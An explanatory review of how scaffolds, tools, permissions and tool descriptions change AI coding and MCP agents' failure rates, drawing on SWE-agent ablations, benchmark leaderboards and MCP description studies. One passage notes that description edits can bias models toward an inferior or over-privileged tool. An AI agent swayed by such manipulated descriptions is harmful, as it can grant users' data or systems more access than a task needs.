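# How tools, permissions and scaffolds change the failure rates of AI agents

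## Scaffolds, tools and permissions, and the comparison with human operators

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. The model on its own takes in and produces text. The software, called a scaffold (or often a "harness"), gives the model tools such as a command line or web search, runs the actions the model requests, manages the history of the work and determines when to stop.

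The same model can run in many scaffolds, with different tools and permissions, so an agent's failures may not all come from the model. Similarly, a human operator may turn the wrong dial through carelessness or because the dials are badly labelled. When analysts of nuclear plants estimate the risk of operator error, they multiply a basic error probability by a factor for the quality of the controls. A risk model for agents could include a similar factor for scaffolds, if their effect on failure rates is large and consistent enough.

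### One small task, step by step

The command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows it through a simple request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

Before the model receives the request, the scaffold adds a much longer text around it. This text includes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language explanation and a list of parameters. The main tool is called "shell". Its explanation begins "Runs a shell command and returns its output", and it has parameters for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model knows about these tools only from this text and from whatever its training taught it about such tools. Next, a message about permissions lists the folders the agent may write to, describes its network access and sets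 out when it must ask the user before running a command. The text ends with a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder, followed by the request itself.

The model's first output is a tool call, which is structured text that names the shell tool and fills in its parameters, here with a command that prints the README. The call does nothing by itself. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress this difference between a proposed action and an executed one. The scaffold has to check the call, run it, or refuse it. Depending on the settings, it may first have to ask the user. It may also run the command in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the command can touch.

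The scaffold then adds the command's output to the history and sends the full history back to the model, which can now work from the README's contents. The next call might edit the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, such as one saying it has added the diagram. In this basic loop, the scaffold then ends the turn without checking the diagram.

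Every call adds to the history, which has to fit in the model's context window. This is the most text the model can handle in one pass, including its own output, and it is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent can make hundreds of calls in a single turn, enough to fill the window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter one when it passes a set threshold. This is called compaction.

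Users can also connect tools that the scaffold's makers did not write. Most of these arrive in Codex through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools on outside servers. In July 2026 the project behind the standard released a new version and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly widespread. Descriptions of outside tools can be loose. Bolin's example is a weather service with "forecast" in its name, an explanation that mentions "weather alerts for a US state", and parameters for latitude and longitude, so a model that needs tomorrow's temperature has to guess whether this is the right tool.

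Outside tools also complicate permissions. In Bolin's account, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have to enforce their own limits. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. So a limit that holds for one tool may not hold for another, and the most damage that one wrong call can do, its blast radius, depends partly on systems that the scaffold does not control.

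Guo and colleagues represent an agent as a model and a harness, $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$, and divide the harness into six parts, most of which appeared in the README task. An observation interface turns the command's output into text for the model. A context manager selects what goes into the prompt, a control loop determines whether the agent continues, and an action interface converts the model's call into a real command. A store keeps the history and files, and a final layer holds the permissions, the sandbox and any tests.

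A configuration is a specific combination of model, scaffold, tools, permissions and settings, such as a limit on the number of steps. Changing any of these creates a different configuration, even if the model and the product keep their names. This can happen unintentionally. An MCP server can alter its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, and an early bug in Codex listed the tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next. Bolin reports only a loss of speed from that bug, but it also meant that the model received different text in two runs that a user would have called identical.

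### Interface quality in human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how often people make errors in work that matters for safety. It calls the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error performance-shaping factors. Mortenson and Boring (2018), in *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*, define them as aspects of the task, the environment or the individual that affect performance, and note that analysts use them in two ways: to find sources of error, and as multipliers on a nominal error probability. In the simplest form, with two factors,

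$$P = P_0 \times F_1 \times F_2$$

where $P_0$ is the error probability under ordinary conditions and each $F$ stands for one condition. A factor of 1 leaves the probability alone, a factor above 1 makes error more likely, and a factor below 1 makes it less likely.

SPAR-H, a method used by analysts at the US nuclear regulator, has eight such factors, including available time, training, written procedures and the interface between operator and machine. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives the nominal probability of error for a simple action, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, as 0.001. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst assigns a factor of 10 for poor labels on a panel and a factor of 2 for stress on the crew. The probability of error is then 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02, or one in fifty attempts instead of one in a thousand.

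The plain formula breaks down when the starting probability is high. A nominal probability of 0.1 and a combined factor of 20 give a "probability" of 2. Jamshidi and Sadeghi (2021), in *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method in Production Systems*, state the usual correction, in which $F$ is the product of all the factors:

$$P = \frac{P_0 \times F}{P_0 \times (F - 1) + 1}$$

With the corrected formula, the same inputs give about 0.69. This formula multiplies the odds of an error (the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing), which can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. The two versions hardly differ for a nuclear operator who errs once in a thousand attempts. The choice between them matters for agents on hard tasks, where they can fail a third of the time or more, whether or not a multiplier turns out to fit agents at all.

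Whaley and colleagues describe one fault that earns an interface a bad rating, an alarm panel with one acknowledge circuit shared by all alarms. An operator who silences one alarm silences them all, and so can clear an alarm before noticing it. Investigations of events at US commercial plants also showed that operators have difficulty controlling a plant when the readings they need are in different places. Other plants gave one piece of equipment several names, or kept full-power alarm limits during low-power running, so that needless alarms hid the relevant one. An agent's scaffold can have similar faults, such as two tools with overlapping names or a command that returns thousands of lines of which one matters.

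SPAR-H sorts interfaces into four levels: good, nominal, poor, and missing or misleading. An instrument that gives a false reading belongs to the last. Whaley and colleagues observe that a typical control-room console may fail ordinary usability standards and still count as nominal, because trained crews can get what they need from it. They judge the console together with the people who have learned to use it. The same may apply to a model that its developer has trained inside one particular scaffold, in which case a rating for the scaffold alone would mean little.

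Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are separate. If a complicated task takes longer, an analyst can easily penalise the crew once for complexity and again for lack of time, and Whaley and colleagues warn repeatedly against counting one influence twice. The arithmetic is not settled even within human reliability analysis. The US regulator paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how a newer method combines such factors. Human reliability analysis offers a way to set up the problem for agents, but its numbers do not apply to them.

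### Where the comparison could fail

An agent's interface is text, sometimes with screenshots. Human operators in a control room have other evidence too. In SPAR-H, a diagnosis can become obvious because the crew smells, hears or feels something that agrees with the instruments. An agent has no such independent evidence unless the scaffold supplies it. Without it, the model will tend to take a wrong tool result as true. This suggests that interface faults could matter more for agents than for people.

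A developer can also rewrite an agent's interface in minutes, whereas a plant's control panel has to be physically rebuilt. This makes bad interfaces easy to fix and to study. Researchers can run the same model on the same task with two versions of a tool description as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with a human operator, who remembers the first attempt. But because interfaces are so easy to change, the one in use may differ from the one tested a month earlier.

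As a loose guide, SPAR-H puts the line between low and adequate training for human operators at roughly six months of relevant experience. Developers can replace a model within that time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models, a selection of those that three companies released between early 2024 and mid-2026. A factor estimated on one model stays useful only if it also applies to the next.

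### Three tests, and the numbers they need

A scaffold effect should therefore be included separately in a risk model only if it is large, consistent across models and tasks, and measurable at reasonable cost. A small table with invented numbers can illustrate the terms needed to discuss the first two criteria.

| Failure rate (invented numbers) | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 20% |
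| Model 2 | 30% | 15% |

Moving Model 1 from scaffold A to scaffold B lowers its failure rate from 40% to 20%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 2, so Model 1 fails twice as often in A as in B. This failure-rate ratio suits the multiplier formula, but it needs careful interpretation. The success rates in the same row, 60% and 80%, have a ratio of only 1.33, so reporting successes makes the same change look smaller. Also, a failure rate that is already 40% can rise by at most a factor of 2.5, to 100%.

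No threshold for a large effect suits every use, but the effect of changing the model is a good yardstick, because people already accept that the choice of model matters. In scaffold A, replacing Model 1 with Model 2 lowers the failure rate by 10 points, half the reduction from moving Model 1 to the better scaffold.

Shares of variance extend that comparison to the whole table. The squared distances of the four rates from their overall average of 26.25% add up to 368.75. Replacing each rate with the average for its scaffold (35% for A, 17.5% for B) gives a sum of 306.25, so differences between scaffolds account for 83% of the variance. The same calculation gives 15% for differences between the two models. These shares depend heavily on what the experimenter chose to compare. For example, adding a very weak third model would raise the models' share without changing anything about the scaffolds.

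The remaining 2% is interaction, which arises because a scaffold's effect depends on the model. It can also depend on the task. Scaffold B lowers Model 1's failure rate by 20 points and Model 2's by only 15, which is a slight interaction in percentage points but none in ratios, since both models fail twice as often in A as in B.

Suppose instead that Model 2 fails 45% of the time in scaffold B. The scaffolds' averages are now 35% and 32.5%, their share of the variance drops below 2%, and the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 83%. Scaffold B halves one model's failure rate and raises the other's by half, but someone who looked only at the scaffolds' share would conclude that scaffolds hardly matter. This pattern would most undermine the idea of a scaffold factor, because no single number for B would be even roughly right for both models.

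The third test is about expense, most of which comes from the extra runs needed to account for chance. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the setting that controls random word choice at zero wherever the model allowed it, and still found that agents often fail to repeat their success on tasks they can solve. A single pass over a benchmark can therefore mislead. If two configurations both fail about 30% of the time and each runs 100 separate tasks, the difference between their measured failure rates has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is narrow enough to detect a scaffold effect of 20 points, and just enough for one of 15, but a difference of 5 or 10 points, like those between the two models in the table, could be chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes roughly 650 runs per configuration, so comparing three models in three scaffolds would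 take nearly 6,000. Giving both configurations the same tasks usually reduces the number, but the runs still have to finish before the models are out of date.

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from safety-critical engineering. They varied the agents' environments slightly by renaming parameters and changing data formats in the tools, and most models handled these changes well. But they ran each benchmark in only one scaffold, and they acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce qualitatively different reliability profiles.

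## SWE-agent: an interface designed for a model

Rabanser and colleagues compared many models without changing the scaffold. In an earlier experiment, *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and redesigned the software it uses to read and edit code. They argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and that software made for people suits them badly. For example, a person can skim past irrelevant text, but every line a model receives takes up room in its context window and may distract it. They called the layer between the model and the computer the agent-computer interface.

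The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests. Most of the comparisons used GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes.

The model solved 11.0% of the Lite tasks with only a Linux shell and 18.0% with the new interface. The paper's headline gain is 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that scored 7.3% and had no worked example of a solved task in its prompt. SWE-agent did have such an example, so 7 points is the fairer figure. On that measure, successes rose by 64%, but the failure rate fell only from 89% to 82%, a factor of 1.09.

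### The viewer, the search commands and the editor

The usual shell command for reading a file prints the whole file, which can be thousands of lines long. SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the number of lines above and below them. The model can scroll or jump to a line. With ordinary shell tools, it would have to work out the next range of lines itself and could make a mistake.

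Three search commands find files by name or look for a term in a file or folder. They return up to 50 matches. If there are more, they return only a message suggesting a narrower query.

The edit command replaces a range of lines in the open file and then displays the result. In a plain shell, the model has to rewrite the whole file or use a find-and-replace program such as sed, which is awkward for changes that span several lines. Neither method shows the model the result.

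The scaffold also keeps its messages short and explicit. When a command prints nothing, the scaffold returns "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output", so the model doesn't have to infer what an empty response means. It shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each, which removes outdated copies of files from the model's context.

### An edit that breaks indentation

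Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so a few missing spaces can stop a program from running. Suppose the open file contains these lines (the code is invented for illustration):

```
120:     if rate is None:
121:         rate = DEFAULT_RATE
122:     return amount * rate
```

The model wants line 121 to look up the rate by region. It replaces the line but supplies four spaces of indentation instead of eight:

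```
120:     if rate is None:
121:     rate = lookup_rate(region)
122:     return amount * rate
```

Python can't load a file that has an "if" line with nothing indented under it. Without a syntax check, the scaffold saves the edit and displays the new lines with no warning. The error first appears when the model next runs a test, and every test that loads the file then fails, even those unrelated to the bug. If the model misreads the cause, its next edit may do more harm. Yang and colleagues describe runs in which a model edited the same snippet again and again, usually after an error like this.

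With the check, the scaffold applies the edit and runs flake8, a standard Python code checker, set to report only serious faults such as bad indentation and undefined names. If flake8 reports an error, the scaffold restores the old file, so the broken version never stays in the project. It also sends the model the error, the lines as edited, and the original lines. When the designers left out the type of error, the model could misdiagnose its mistake, and when they left out the rejected version, it repeated the same command more often. With all three, the model can resend the line with eight spaces.

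The check can miss a bad edit. If the model had instead indented line 122 by eight spaces, the file would be valid Python and would pass flake8, but the function would return nothing whenever a caller supplied a rate. The check also restricts the order of some edits. One rejected edit removed a parameter from the first line of a function whose body still used it. To delete the parameter, an agent has to change the body first or change both at once.

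### The ablations

An ablation removes or alters one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. Yang and colleagues ablated each part of the interface. They classified failures by type only for the full version, so the last column below is based on their explanations and design reasons, not on error counts.

| Version of the interface | Solved on SWE-bench Lite | Error the original feature was meant to prevent |
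|---|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% | |
| Edit command without syntax check | 15.0% | Broken code, followed by repeated repairs |
| No edit command | 10.3% | Unnoticed bad edits, needless rewriting of whole files |
| No search commands | 15.7% | Floods of matches, slow wandering through folders |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% | Paging through every match until the budget runs out |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | Editing with too little of the code in view |
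| Viewer shows whole file | 12.7% | Distraction by irrelevant code |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | Reliance on outdated file contents |
| No worked example | 16.3% | Misuse of unfamiliar commands |

The search that showed results one at a time imitated editors that programmers like, but the agent did worse with it than with no search commands. GPT-4 Turbo tended to look at every match, while a person stops paging once the matches look unpromising.

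The effects of removing commands are not additive. Removing the edit command lowered the score by 7.7 points and removing the search commands lowered it by 2.3, a total of 10.0, yet the shell-only agent, which had neither, scored only 7.0 points below the full interface. Treating each row as a separate factor would be the double counting that Whaley and colleagues warn against.

Some of the smaller drops may also be chance. Six runs of the full interface each solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but together they solved 32.7%, so each run solved a rather different set. The paper's figures for repeated attempts imply that a run's score should have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is more than these six runs showed. A gap of less than about 4 points between two single runs could therefore be luck. That includes the 3-point drop from removing the syntax check, but the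 drops from removing the editor, showing results one at a time and showing whole files are larger.

Editing remained hard even with the check. Just over half of the runs on the full benchmark had at least one rejected edit, and after one rejection the chance of eventually making a valid edit fell from 90.5% to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to sort the unsolved Lite tasks by cause. It attributed 23.4% to failed edits the agent never recovered from and 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow, which an interface can do little to prevent.

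The study also shows little about how the interface affects other models. SWE-agent scored 13.0% on Lite with Claude 3 Opus, but the study has no shell-only score for that model. In a small trial on 37 development tasks, doubling the viewer to 200 lines lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 15.1% to 10.8%, but Claude 3 Opus's only from 8.1% to 7.1%.

### Back to the plain shell

The SWE-agent group later built mini-swe-agent, which has almost none of this interface and gives the model only a shell. Its project page describes it as some 100 lines of Python, though that covers only the central agent class. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the software at about 9,000 lines.

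Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent in the official February 2026 run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers confirmed to be solvable. Guo and colleagues list 77.6% for the same model in OpenHands, a much richer scaffold with file editing, web browsing and interactive Python. The difference is four tasks. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium, with the same tools, made a larger difference, reducing the model's score in mini-SWE-agent to 74.4%.

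For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the same survey lists scores from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, a scaffold with a more fixed repair procedure. Much of this 20-point spread may come from the model. The 33.6% run dates from June 2024, and the other entries, where they specify a version, used an updated model that Anthropic released under the same name that October. Without the June run, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%. Comparing the full spread with the four-task difference for Opus 4.5 may therefore overstate how much the importance of scaffolds has declined.

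Comparing the plain shell with the best richer open scaffold that Guo and colleagues list for each model gives a better view of the trend:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Richer scaffold | Gap in points | Failure-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 10.4 | 1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% (SWE-agent with tools) | 7.5 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 | 1.04 |

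The gap in points shrinks steadily, but the ratio barely changes until the last row. All three rows mix separate submissions, which may differ in reasoning settings and retries. The name mini-SWE-agent also covers more than one configuration. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from mini-SWE-agent versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses structured tool calls. They also changed how they set the randomness of the model's output.

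Opus 4.5 may not be typical of its generation, since two models of the same generation can respond differently to a change of scaffold. *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on the results aggregator Wizwand, lists Opus 4.5 at between 77.8% and 79.0% in three scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company and year, scores 76.0% in SWE-agent but 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Wizwand's companion page, *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, shows the same pattern on a harder benchmark, where Opus 4.5 loses 1.4 points in the plain shell and Sonnet 4.5 loses 7.5. These figures are second-hand.

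More recent results favor the plain shell. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard based on the company's own tests, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a shell, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% in the plain shell and 85.8% in Claude Code. Both models took about four times as long per task in the plain shell and cost two to three times as much, so part of its lead may come from the extra work. By September 2026 the top score was 97.0%, again with only a shell, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. About 15 tasks remain unsolved at that score, too few to compare scaffolds well.

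The narrowing also doesn't extend to every kind of task. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) points out that the SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent comparisons both concern changes to existing code. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets broader command-line tasks. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results on it in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. These results also come from public submissions with different prompts and budgets, so controlled comparisons of current scaffolds, such as the one on SWE-Bench Pro V2, are better evidence.

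### Stronger models, or models trained on the shell

Where the gap did narrow, newer models may be better at coping with a poor interface, since the shell itself has not improved. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes the same problem that Yang and colleagues found, which is that sed gives no warning and still reports success when it can't find the text it is supposed to replace. But a capable model can inspect the file afterwards or write its own small editing tool, which Live-SWE-agent encourages. *Lita* (2025) supports this explanation most directly. In its tests with strong models, an agent with only a terminal could match or beat the same agent with a fuller set of tools, while weaker models still needed explicit tools for editing and reasoning.

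Newer models also edit differently. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a full tool set with a plain shell for four models and counted how often each model returned to a file it had already edited. All four made fewer of these repeat edits with the shell. The largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, made 4.6 per task with the full tool set and 1.5 with the shell. On a separate set of terminal tasks, all four created or replaced whole files more often when using the shell, a habit that Yang and colleagues had considered error-prone. Repeatedly patching the same file is no longer a particular weakness of the shell, but fewer repeat edits don't prove better work, because some are useful corrections.

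The rival explanation is that developers now train models on shell work. *SWE-OPD* (2026), for instance, trains and tests its model in the same scaffold, which has a shell, a text-replacing editor and a command to end the task. A model trained this way has practised the commands that GPT-4 Turbo used poorly.

Most of the evidence fits both accounts, because the stronger models have usually also had more of this training. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that attempts to write a file in OpenHands succeeded 29.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 97.7% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The second model is 60 times larger, but it is also specialized for code.

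One row in Wizwand's table helps a little to separate the effects of general strength and training. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, scores 70.6% in SWE-agent, 71.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than Qwen in SWE-agent and OpenHands but lower in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a plain shell. If only general strength mattered, the stronger model should have been less affected by the interface. Training more likely explains Qwen's steady scores, though perhaps not training in one particular product, since the GPT and Claude models on Vals AI's leaderboard did better outside their makers' scaffolds.

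A proper test would be to train one copy of a base model on shell tasks and another on the same tasks with designed tools, then run both copies in both interfaces. If each copy did clearly better in the interface it was trained with, that would suggest the advantage comes from training.

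## Tool descriptions and the number of tools on offer

Yang and colleagues designed every SWE-agent command themselves and could reword a message when the model misread it. Agents that get their tools from MCP servers depend on descriptions written by thousands of unconnected developers. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the tool descriptions on 10,831 public MCP servers with the code behind them.

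The language model GPT-4o mini made the comparisons. It listed the problems with each description and grouped similar ones, which left 18 recurring faults. Wang and colleagues sorted these into four categories: accuracy (whether the description matches the code), functionality (whether it makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it), completeness and conciseness. The counts are estimates because a small model did the labelling.

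The most common fault was a repeated tool name, which affected 7,894 servers, or about 73%. Many developers choose generic names such as "read_file" or "get_data". Many of these repeats may do no harm, because two tools with the same name can only confuse an agent that has access to both. Other faults cause trouble even when an agent uses only one server. In 3,449 cases the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it left out what the tool returns.

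Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, applied a stricter standard and found at least one fault in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. Three models scored each description from 1 to 5 on its purpose, guidance on use, limitations, explanation of parameters, length and examples, and an average below 3 on any of these counted as a fault. A simple tool could therefore fail just for lacking an example. More worryingly, 56% of the descriptions did not make the tool's purpose clear. Descriptions from companies and other official bodies scored no better than those from volunteers. For instance, the full description of PayPal's tool for creating invoices is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link".

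### One poor description and its repair

This description is invented, but it has several of the common faults:

```
get_data
Gets sales data.
  store: text
  from:  text
  to:    text
```

A repaired version might look like this:

```
get_daily_store_sales
Returns one store's total sales for each day in a range of past
dates, in US dollars. Leaves out days when the store did not open.
For today's running total, use get_live_store_sales.
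  store: four-digit store number, not the store's name
  from:  first day wanted, as yyyy-mm-dd
  to:    the day AFTER the last day wanted, as yyyy-mm-dd
```

Suppose a user asks for a store's total sales in March. With the poor description, the model could go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | What the model does | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| No tool called | Replies that it has no access to sales figures | No |
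| Wrong tool | Calls the tool for today's running total | Often not |
| Malformed parameters | Leaves out the store | Usually |
| Well-formed but wrong parameters | Gives 31 March as the end date and loses that day's sales | No |
| Misread output | Takes the missing days for lost records and reports the month as incomplete | No |

The tool works as its developer intended in every row (tools that return wrong results are a separate problem). Only malformed parameters reliably produce an error message, because the scaffold or the server can check a call against the parameter list. Other mistakes can go unnoticed, as when a total leaves out one day but looks correct.

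Hasan and colleagues give a real example of a tool description with unclear dates. A popular server for Yahoo Finance has a tool for past share prices. The model can specify either a "period" or a start and end, but the description does not give the exact names of the date parameters or their format. In the scenario they describe, a model that needs prices around one month uses the period instead and downloads several years of data. With a modified copy of the server that names both parameters and specifies the format, the model requests only the dates it needs. The agent may answer correctly either way, but the vague description makes the answer slower and more expensive.

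### Descriptions and the choice of tool

To measure how descriptions affect tool selection, Wang and colleagues replaced every tool's name with a random identifier, so that only the description could influence the model's choice. This was a sensible control, but it meant they did not test repeated names, the most common fault.

One study tested GPT-4o mini with better and worse tool descriptions for ten kinds of server, using 100 requests for each kind. The requests ranged from "Read file." to a full explanation with the exact path. The model chose a tool 17.8% of the time when its description made the function clear and 6.2% when it did not. Accurate descriptions raised the selection rate by 8.8 percentage points, complete ones by 5.9 and concise ones by only 1.5. Completeness added 3.6 points when requests were short and 8.3 when they were detailed, while a clear statement of function helped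 most with short requests.

A second experiment used groups of five real servers that did the same job, with the description of one server in each group rewritten. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The 20% assumes random choice and was not measured before the rewrite, so the model may already have been choosing some of these servers more often than that.

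A larger problem is that all five servers could do the job, so choosing another one would not have been an error. The competing versions in the first experiment also ran identical code. Both experiments therefore show that descriptions influence the model's choice, but not that poor descriptions make agents fail. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that some edits to a description can greatly increase how often models choose a tool over its competitors. A developer could use such edits to promote an inferior tool, or one with more privileges than the task needs.

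### Better descriptions on whole tasks

Hasan and colleagues measured task completion on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools and 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every automatic check. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the tool descriptions, based partly on logs of real calls that had succeeded or failed. The table compares results with the original and rewritten descriptions.

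| Model | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, rewritten | Failure-rate ratio | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 1.16 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 1.08 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 1.01 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 1.07 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. But Hasan and colleagues ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions. For the other three models, they took the results for the original descriptions from the benchmark's paper, because one full run costs between $75 and $600. Part of the difference for those models may come from the change of setup. GLM-4.5 also could not run the tasks in one of the six areas with the new descriptions.

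Qwen3-Next solved 49 tasks with the rewritten descriptions and 36 with the originals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Its average number of steps fell by about a quarter. The best-controlled comparison therefore supports the finding that rewritten descriptions increase success, but not that they add steps. However, Qwen3-Next got a shorter rewrite, without examples or explanations of parameters, to save space in its context window. The paper also reports that about three-quarters of the model's tasks took more steps, which is consistent with a lower average only if the remaining tasks took far fewer.

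Richer descriptions could lead to more steps, since they give the model more to try and check. On one navigation task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps with richer descriptions instead of 9, and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8, but the run still counted as a failure. Hasan and colleagues found that runs that passed most of their checks often failed because they reached the benchmark's step limit. The value of a better description may therefore depend on the step limit.

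Results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task area. Judging by the success rates, three of these declines were of one task each. The largest decline was in web search, where GLM-4.5 solved 10 of 55 tasks instead of 15, but Hasan and colleagues had replaced the benchmark's search server for that area. Qwen3-Next, which used the same search server both times, didn't get worse in any area. The evidence that better descriptions do harm is therefore weak, but the benefits were very uneven. All four models gained at least 15 points in finance, while in navigation GPT-4.1 gained 22 points and GLM-4.5 gained nothing.

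Longer descriptions did not always help. In finance, GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% of the tasks when the descriptions contained only the purpose and guidance on use, against 57.5% with the full rewrite and 40% with the originals. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the content. The guidance for the share-price tool included an instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, which a user of that tool has to know. The section on limitations, also written by GPT-4.1 mini, contained a vague warning about an unresolved contradiction. In navigation, however, the short version did worse than the full one (20% against 31%). The short and full versions differed by only four or five tasks in each area, so some of the difference between areas may be chance. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five combinations they tested.

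### From 15 tools to thousands

Even when tools are well described, a model is less likely to choose the right one when it has more to choose from. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud built to give agents access to thousands of its operations. In the paper's tests on ToolBench, a public benchmark, Qwen3.6-plus selected the right tool 92.4% of the time with 15 tools in view and 78.2% of the time with 640. The failure rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, a ratio of 2.9. That is much larger than any ratio in the table above, but it is for choosing a tool, not completing a task.

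Alibaba shortens the list of tools by searching the catalogue first and showing the model only the 15 best matches. The search compares both meaning and exact words, and the exact matching helps with product names and technical identifiers. When the catalogue held 640 ToolBench tools, the model chose more accurately with every search method tested than with the full list. On Alibaba's own catalogue, the full list no longer fitted in the context window at 752 tools. With the search, the model still chose correctly 81.6% of the time from 3,616 tools.

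A shortlist adds a new way to fail, since the search may leave out the right tool. Alibaba's search included it 98.2% of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from the model's choice among the 15 shortlisted tools. An older method that used only similarity of meaning included the right tool 83.1% of the time, which limited the model's accuracy to 72.1%. Compared with showing 372 tools at once, Alibaba's search reportedly reduced tokens per request from about 506,000 to 21,000 and time from 56 seconds to 6. All these figures come from Alibaba, which developed the search.

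Anthropic offers a similar feature, Tool Search, which lets the model search for tools when it needs them. Hasan and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether better descriptions improve this kind of search. Descriptions could matter even more here, because the search may never return a tool if its description is poor enough. Alibaba's search index, for example, consists of the tools' names and descriptions.

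### Why a count of tools is a poor measure

The number of tools is only a rough guide to how much the model has to read. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) assumes roughly 200 tokens per description. Alibaba's 120 networking tools take up more than 166,000 tokens in Qwen models, or about 1,400 each. On those figures, Alibaba's 120 tools take up more tokens than 800 tools with 200-token descriptions.

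Similarity between tools probably matters too. When the right tool was among 15 retrieved from Alibaba's catalogue, Qwen3.6-plus chose correctly only about 83% of the time, compared with 92.4% with 15 ToolBench tools. A search returns the tools that best match the request, so the wrong ones are often similar to the right one. The requests and the tools also differed between the two tests, so similarity may not explain the whole gap.

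Repantis and colleagues at Meta found that list length affects tool choice even when the lists are very short. They trained a small program to decide how many search results to give the model for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it was always given five tools. The gap was wider, 76.8% to 60.9%, when the right tool was on the list but not in first place. One of their test catalogues contains functions with nearly identical names, including "calc_area_triangle", "calculate_triangle_area" and "calculate_area".

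The overall percentages appear to cover only requests for which the right tool was on the list, and shorter lists leave it out more often. On ToolBench, a fixed list of five included the right tool 64.7% of the time and the variable list 61.9%. On hard requests, where the search ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the variable list included it 16.7% of the time, while the fixed list never did because it holds only the top five.

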